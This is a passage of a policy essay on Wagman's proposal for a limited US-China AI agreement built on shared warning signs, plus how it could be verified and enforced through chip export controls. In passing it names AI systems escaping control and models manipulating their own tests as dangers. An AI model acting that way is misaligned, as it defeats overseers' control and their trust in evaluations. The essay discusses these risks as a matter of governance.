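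Wagman (2026), who has chaired FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a limited pact could work under these conditions in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. In her view, the two countries will not agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but neither gains if a system escapes control or helps to cause a biological catastrophe. She thinks they should therefore agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models becoming better at manipulating their tests. When the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

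This avoids the hardest part of clubs, since neither side would have to certify the other's laws. It also needs less goodwill than the mutual restraint Martin and Kelly argue for, because Wagman assumes each side will be tempted to cheat. She accepts that verification will never be perfect, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying makes sense.

Some of her warning signs would be much easier for a rival to check than others. A sudden increase in computing power might show up in chip sales or a data centre's electricity use. But a laboratory's use of AI in its own research is visible only from inside, so the pact would need inspectors both governments had reason to trust.

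Punishing cheating would be difficult too. Washington already denies China its best chips for reasons unrelated to safety, so it has less left to withhold. It could offer to relax the controls in stages as China complied, so that access depended on China's conduct rather than on rivalry. The administration has shown with the H200 that it will trade chip access for money. No one has tested whether it would trade access for inspections, and China's small orders suggest that the offer is losing value while the two governments wait.
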